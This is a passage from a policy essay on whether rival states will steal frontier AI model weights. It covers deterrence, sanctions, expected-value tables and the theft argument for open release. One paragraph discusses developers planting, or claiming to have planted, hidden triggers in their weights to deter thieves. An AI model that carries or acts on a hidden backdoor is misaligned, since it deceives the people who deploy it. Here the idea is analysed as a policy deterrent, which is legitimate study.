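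They also come close to accepting the strong claim. They call security against a superpower "implausible", and say that the attempt would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies, and be ineffective. They would instead protect weights from well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. They worry less about a rival superpower having a copy than about a public release, which would give terrorists a model that could help make biological weapons. But if China had a copy, somebody could steal or leak the weights from there too.

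One proposed deterrent could work even if nobody detects the theft. Developers could announce that they have planted hidden triggers in their weights, whether or not they have, because a thief cannot easily rule them out. This would probably matter more to an army that wanted to run weapons with the model than to hackers who could check its work.

Critics question whether MAIM would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that somebody may always fail to get the message. The paper also predicts that the arrangement would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project needs. It warns that threats of sabotage could lead towards nuclear war, but says an unrestrained race would also raise that risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful.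 It says that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that states could improve both abilities.

A silent theft would undermine those conditions. If China had secretly copied an American model, destroying the American data centre would leave the Chinese copy running, and the United States would not know that it had a second project to watch. But having a copy might also make China feel safe enough not to sabotage the original. MAIM therefore gives little reason to expect states to refrain from stealing weights, and some reason to expect them to try.

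### The threats of 2026

In 2026 the United States threatened China's AI companies more often than it punished them. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, but in June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese AI model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). China's commerce ministry answered that it would take "all necessary measures" (Global Times, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

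After the American agencies' distillation advisory in September, the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. In the same statement, it also pointed out that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

On 19 October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding: his start-up, an incubator that had invested in it, and three entities linked to the incubator. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the penalties for the incubator's funds, which include a freeze on their property and a ban on most transactions with them, apart from importing goods. The government had first used this law in February, against Operation Zero, as King & Spalding's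 *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains. The October sanctions could hurt an investment fund, but they came more than four years after Ding began copying Google's files and did not apply to the Chinese government or the country's main AI developers.

China said it would take "necessary measures" in response but did not specify them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China also objected when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* predicts that China's most damaging response to tougher sanctions would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. China knows that Washington therefore has to consider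 the harm a punishment would do to the United States.

Making copying harder seems to have achieved more than threatening to punish it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that American developers' safeguards against distillation helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also requires licences when Chinese companies use large amounts of advanced computing abroad. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access entirely.

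Such restrictions slow Chinese developers without requiring proof of theft, but they leave Washington with less to threaten. A penalty deters only if the other side can avoid it by behaving well. Just Security therefore recommends increasing sanctions in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them. If China expects to lose access to American chips whatever it does, threatening that access won't deter it from stealing American weights.

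### When the stakes are too high

A state that expects a rival's model to decide the balance of power has much more to fear from not having it than from being caught stealing it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The prospect of sanctions on some companies would hardly deter a government willing to contemplate such an attack from stealing a file. The obvious precedent is the Soviet Union's theft of atomic bomb secrets, for which Klaus Fuchs went to prison but the Soviet government suffered no clear penalty.

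The formula gives the same answer. If a state values a model at $1 trillion and a $1 billion attempt to steal it has a 10% chance of success, the state's expected gain is $99 billion. With q at 10.5%, the threatened punishment would have to cost the state more than $900 billion to deter it, which is over two years' worth of China's exports to the United States. The victim would also care more about such a model and might threaten something far worse than sanctions. But the victim would still have to notice the theft, preferably before the thief had used the model to make itself harder to punish.

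How far fear of punishment holds a state back therefore depends on who is stealing and what:

| State and target | What it could lose | Would punishment deter it? |
|---|---|---|
| American ally, most models | Military protection, shared intelligence, easy access to chips | Usually |
| China, a model already on sale | Trade and what access to chips remains | Probably, because it would gain little |
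| China, an unreleased model it thinks decisive | The same, and possibly much more | Probably not, if it expects to stay hidden |
| Russia, an unreleased model | Little that existing sanctions have spared | Only slightly |
| North Korea, any useful model | Very little | Hardly at all |

Allies may not hold back either. Israel ran Jonathan Pollard as a spy inside American naval intelligence in the 1980s. Pollard spent 30 years in prison, but the alliance survived. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking despite heavy sanctions. Its lack of chips and top-class operations probably does more than fear to keep it from stealing weights.

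The weak claim requires only one state that can steal the weights and that punishment does not deter. China meets both conditions if it believes that an American developer has a decisive model and that nobody will notice the weights being copied. Fear of punishment is therefore a good reason to doubt that states will steal every leading model, but it gives a developer little assurance that its best model is safe.

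## "They will steal it anyway" as a case for open release

Some advocates of open release argue that if China will steal an American model's weights whatever its developer does, keeping them secret only deprives everyone else of them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in his July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Some people wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. Zuckerberg wrote that this would not work because America's adversaries are great at espionage, "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make it harder. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

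The model Meta published that day does fit on a thumb drive, as the remark claimed. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and shops sell one-terabyte thumb drives. But a thief also has to plug the drive into a machine that can read the weights and allows copying them, which is the hard part at a careful developer.

Four months earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar point as a joke. Fortune (2024) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had asked him "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and described AI as part of an economic war with China. Andreessen replied that American AI laboratories were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", so OpenAI must be nationalised immediately. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen was mocking closed development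 and did not want the government to intervene. In the same post, Andreessen assumed that China was already downloading the laboratories' research and code every night. He gave no evidence for this, and he was referring to research and code rather than weights.

Andreessen argued for openness more seriously that month, in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024), he says that a spy can steal a company's code by hiring a cleaner to plug in a USB stick at three in the morning. He concludes that it is safer to publish the code and write it so that it stays secure when everyone can read it. This is sound advice for code because something else stays secret. People can read the software that protects a bank's website without having the bank's key. Weights are more like the key, because anyone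 who copies them has what needed protecting.

### What Zuckerberg and Andreessen did next

Zuckerberg became more cautious for a while. In July 2025, he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

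In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which, according to Fortune (2026), it had trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) expected Meta to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark within weeks, while Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) expected Muse Spark to stay closed. In November Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, was still closed.

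This suggests that the prospect of theft was not enough to decide what Meta published. Zuckerberg may still have believed the argument, since a company can expect China to steal its model and want to charge everyone else for it.

Andreessen has been more consistent. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model "a profound gift to the world". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still uses the theft premise. The summary of a talk by his partner *Ben Horowitz* (2026) claims that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". That is weak evidence, because an employee's nationality does not show that they are spying. The claim is also again about secrets in general rather than weights.

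### The argument step by step

Zuckerberg and Andreessen left some of the reasoning unstated. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Rival states will get the weights whatever the developer does.
2. Secrecy therefore keeps the weights only from allies, domestic companies, researchers and the public.
3. These people would do more good with the weights than harm.
4. So the developer should publish them.

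The first step needs the strong claim, or something close to it. The weak claim could be true even if most models are never stolen, so it is not enough for a developer, who has to decide about one model at a time. Even if theft is likely, there is still some chance that secrecy works, and publishing the weights would remove it.

Even if theft were certain, it would not follow that developers should release the weights openly. A theft usually gives the weights to one state, in secret and after a delay, whereas publishing gives them to every state, company and criminal at once. That delay can matter a lot when a model leads for only a few months. Critics call American export controls on AI models futile because models spread anyway, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that even a restriction that fails "fails slowly". The paper is concerned with allies who lose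 access in the meantime, but the delay also holds back rivals.

A state that steals the weights also has good reasons not to publish them. Publishing would reveal the theft, help the developer find out how it happened, and give the state's rivals the same model. The stolen copy might still leak, or the state might sell it, but neither is certain.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which has little to do with theft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that developers can keep weights from a superpower, but they worry more about a public release. So one can believe that China will get the weights and still think that publishing a dangerous model would be a serious mistake.

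Khosla's comparison with the atomic bomb supports the same point. The Soviet Union stole the design, but hardly anyone thinks the United States should therefore have published it in 1945. Even if it had, the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium would have held most countries back. Access to chips is a weaker obstacle to using a published model, because many organisations can buy or rent enough of them to run it.

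Publishing is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps its weights secret can still publish them later. Bengio and colleagues explain that a website such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made. The developer also cannot make those people install a fix if it later finds a dangerous flaw.

### Who would have the model after two years

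Suppose that a developer has a model that many others want and could afford to run: one main rival state, four other hostile states, 30 criminal groups, and 500 friendly governments, companies and universities. If the developer keeps the weights secret, there is a 50% chance that the main rival steals them within two years, and nobody else gets them. If it publishes them, everybody downloads a copy. The expected number of holders, apart from the developer, is then:

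| Who has the weights | Secret, 50% chance of theft | Secret, certain theft | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Other hostile states | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Criminal groups | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Friendly organisations | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1 | 535 |

These numbers are invented, but 30 criminal groups is not an absurd guess. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for running Kimi K3. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, 64 chips would cost about $2.4 million. A criminal group could also rent the chips or accept a slower setup.

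Publishing the model increases the expected number of hostile users from 0.5 to 35. If a stolen copy had a 20% chance of leaking to everyone, the expected number under secrecy would rise to 3.9, still below 35. The difference is larger if we count how long they have the model. If a theft is equally likely at any time in the two years, it happens halfway through on average, so hostile users would have the model for an expected total of half a year under secrecy, compared with 70 years if it is published.

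Counting holders this way treats China as no more important than one criminal gang. Suppose instead that China could do as much harm as 100 gangs, and each of the other hostile states as much as ten. The expected harm is then 50 gangs' worth under secrecy and 170 after publication. Even if only China mattered, publishing would double the chance that it has the weights, from 50% to 100%.

The table also shows what secrecy costs, because 500 friendly organisations go without the model. To include their side, let B be the good that release would do, H the harm from all hostile users except the main rival, R the harm the rival could do, and p the chance that it steals the weights. Release is worth B − H − R, and secrecy is worth −p × R, so release is better if

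B > H + (1 − p) × R

If theft is certain, R drops out, but B still has to exceed H. The theft premise therefore matters only for some models:

| Model | B | H | R | Publish if theft is impossible? | If it is 50% likely? | If it is certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | 10 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mainly useful to a rival army | 10 | 4 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful to terrorists | 10 | 15 | 8 | No | No | No |

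In the middle row, the chance of theft decides the question, so Zuckerberg's premise is relevant there. It is a fair reply to someone like Khosla, who objected to publishing mainly because of China. But the formula assumes that a late theft does as much harm as an early one. If theft happens on average halfway through the two years, and the harm depends on how long the rival has the model, then publishing and secrecy come out equal in the middle row when the chance of theft is 50%.

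Companies can also keep their weights secret and improve their security. Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared Zuckerberg's letter with an article that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the same month. Altman wanted American companies to improve their security so that hackers could not steal model weights. In the formula, better security lowers p and makes secrecy more attractive. Zuckerberg's complaint that most companies had not made theft difficult supports Altman's policy as much as his own.

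### The 2026 debate

Theft played almost no part in the argument over open release when it intensified again in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 triggered the renewed argument. There were reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July a group of companies and industry organisations answered with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement hosted on Microsoft's website. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signers on the first day, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports more than 270 by 3 August. The signers include Nvidia, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's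 lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

The signers argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They come closest to the theft premise when they remark that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This means only that closed models are not perfectly secure. The signers do not mention espionage or China, and they never argue that rivals will get the weights anyway.

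There are two likely reasons for this. The immediate dispute was over whether Americans could use models that Chinese companies had already published, and the theft of American weights has no bearing on that. Some of the signers also sell access to closed models, so they would not want to say publicly that keeping weights secret is pointless.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His list did not include protecting weights from theft either. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic admitted that it could not stop a state from stealing its weights.

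The law firm Mishcon de Reya came closer to the old argument in its response to Amodei, warning that restricting access "will not prevent sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities". That is probably true, but the claim does not depend on theft, because those actors could also train a model or buy access to one.

### Better reasons to publish

The best arguments for open release don't depend on theft. One is that it protects allies against losing access to US models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers did not get Fable back until 1 July. If a British hospital or a French power company has its own copy of an open-weight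 model, and the chips to run it, the US government cannot switch it off.

Defenders may also gain, depending on the danger. A company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own software. Biology is less promising for defenders, since Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He suggests testing each model before release instead of assuming that openness helps either side, which seems right to me.

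Another argument is that Chinese open-weight models already offer much of what an American release would. If criminals can download Kimi K3, an American company adds little risk by publishing a model that is no more capable. Bengio and colleagues call this added risk the "marginal risk" of a release.

The very best models are well ahead of the free ones at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of tests that the British and American governments ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of success. The most capable closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched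 off the closed models' safeguards, as anyone could do if the weights were published. So the argument that states will steal the weights anyway supports publishing models that are about as good as the free ones, but gives much less support to publishing the leading model.

Even then, Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

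The last of these arguments is that open release would spread power more widely. If a few companies control the most capable models, they can set prices, choose their customers and decide what everyone else may do with AI. Theft would not fix this, because a secret copy in Beijing does not give a startup in Ohio or a university in Kenya access to the model. Publishing the weights would help them if they could get enough chips to run it. That is a serious reason to publish a model that is safe to publish, whether or not it has already been stolen.
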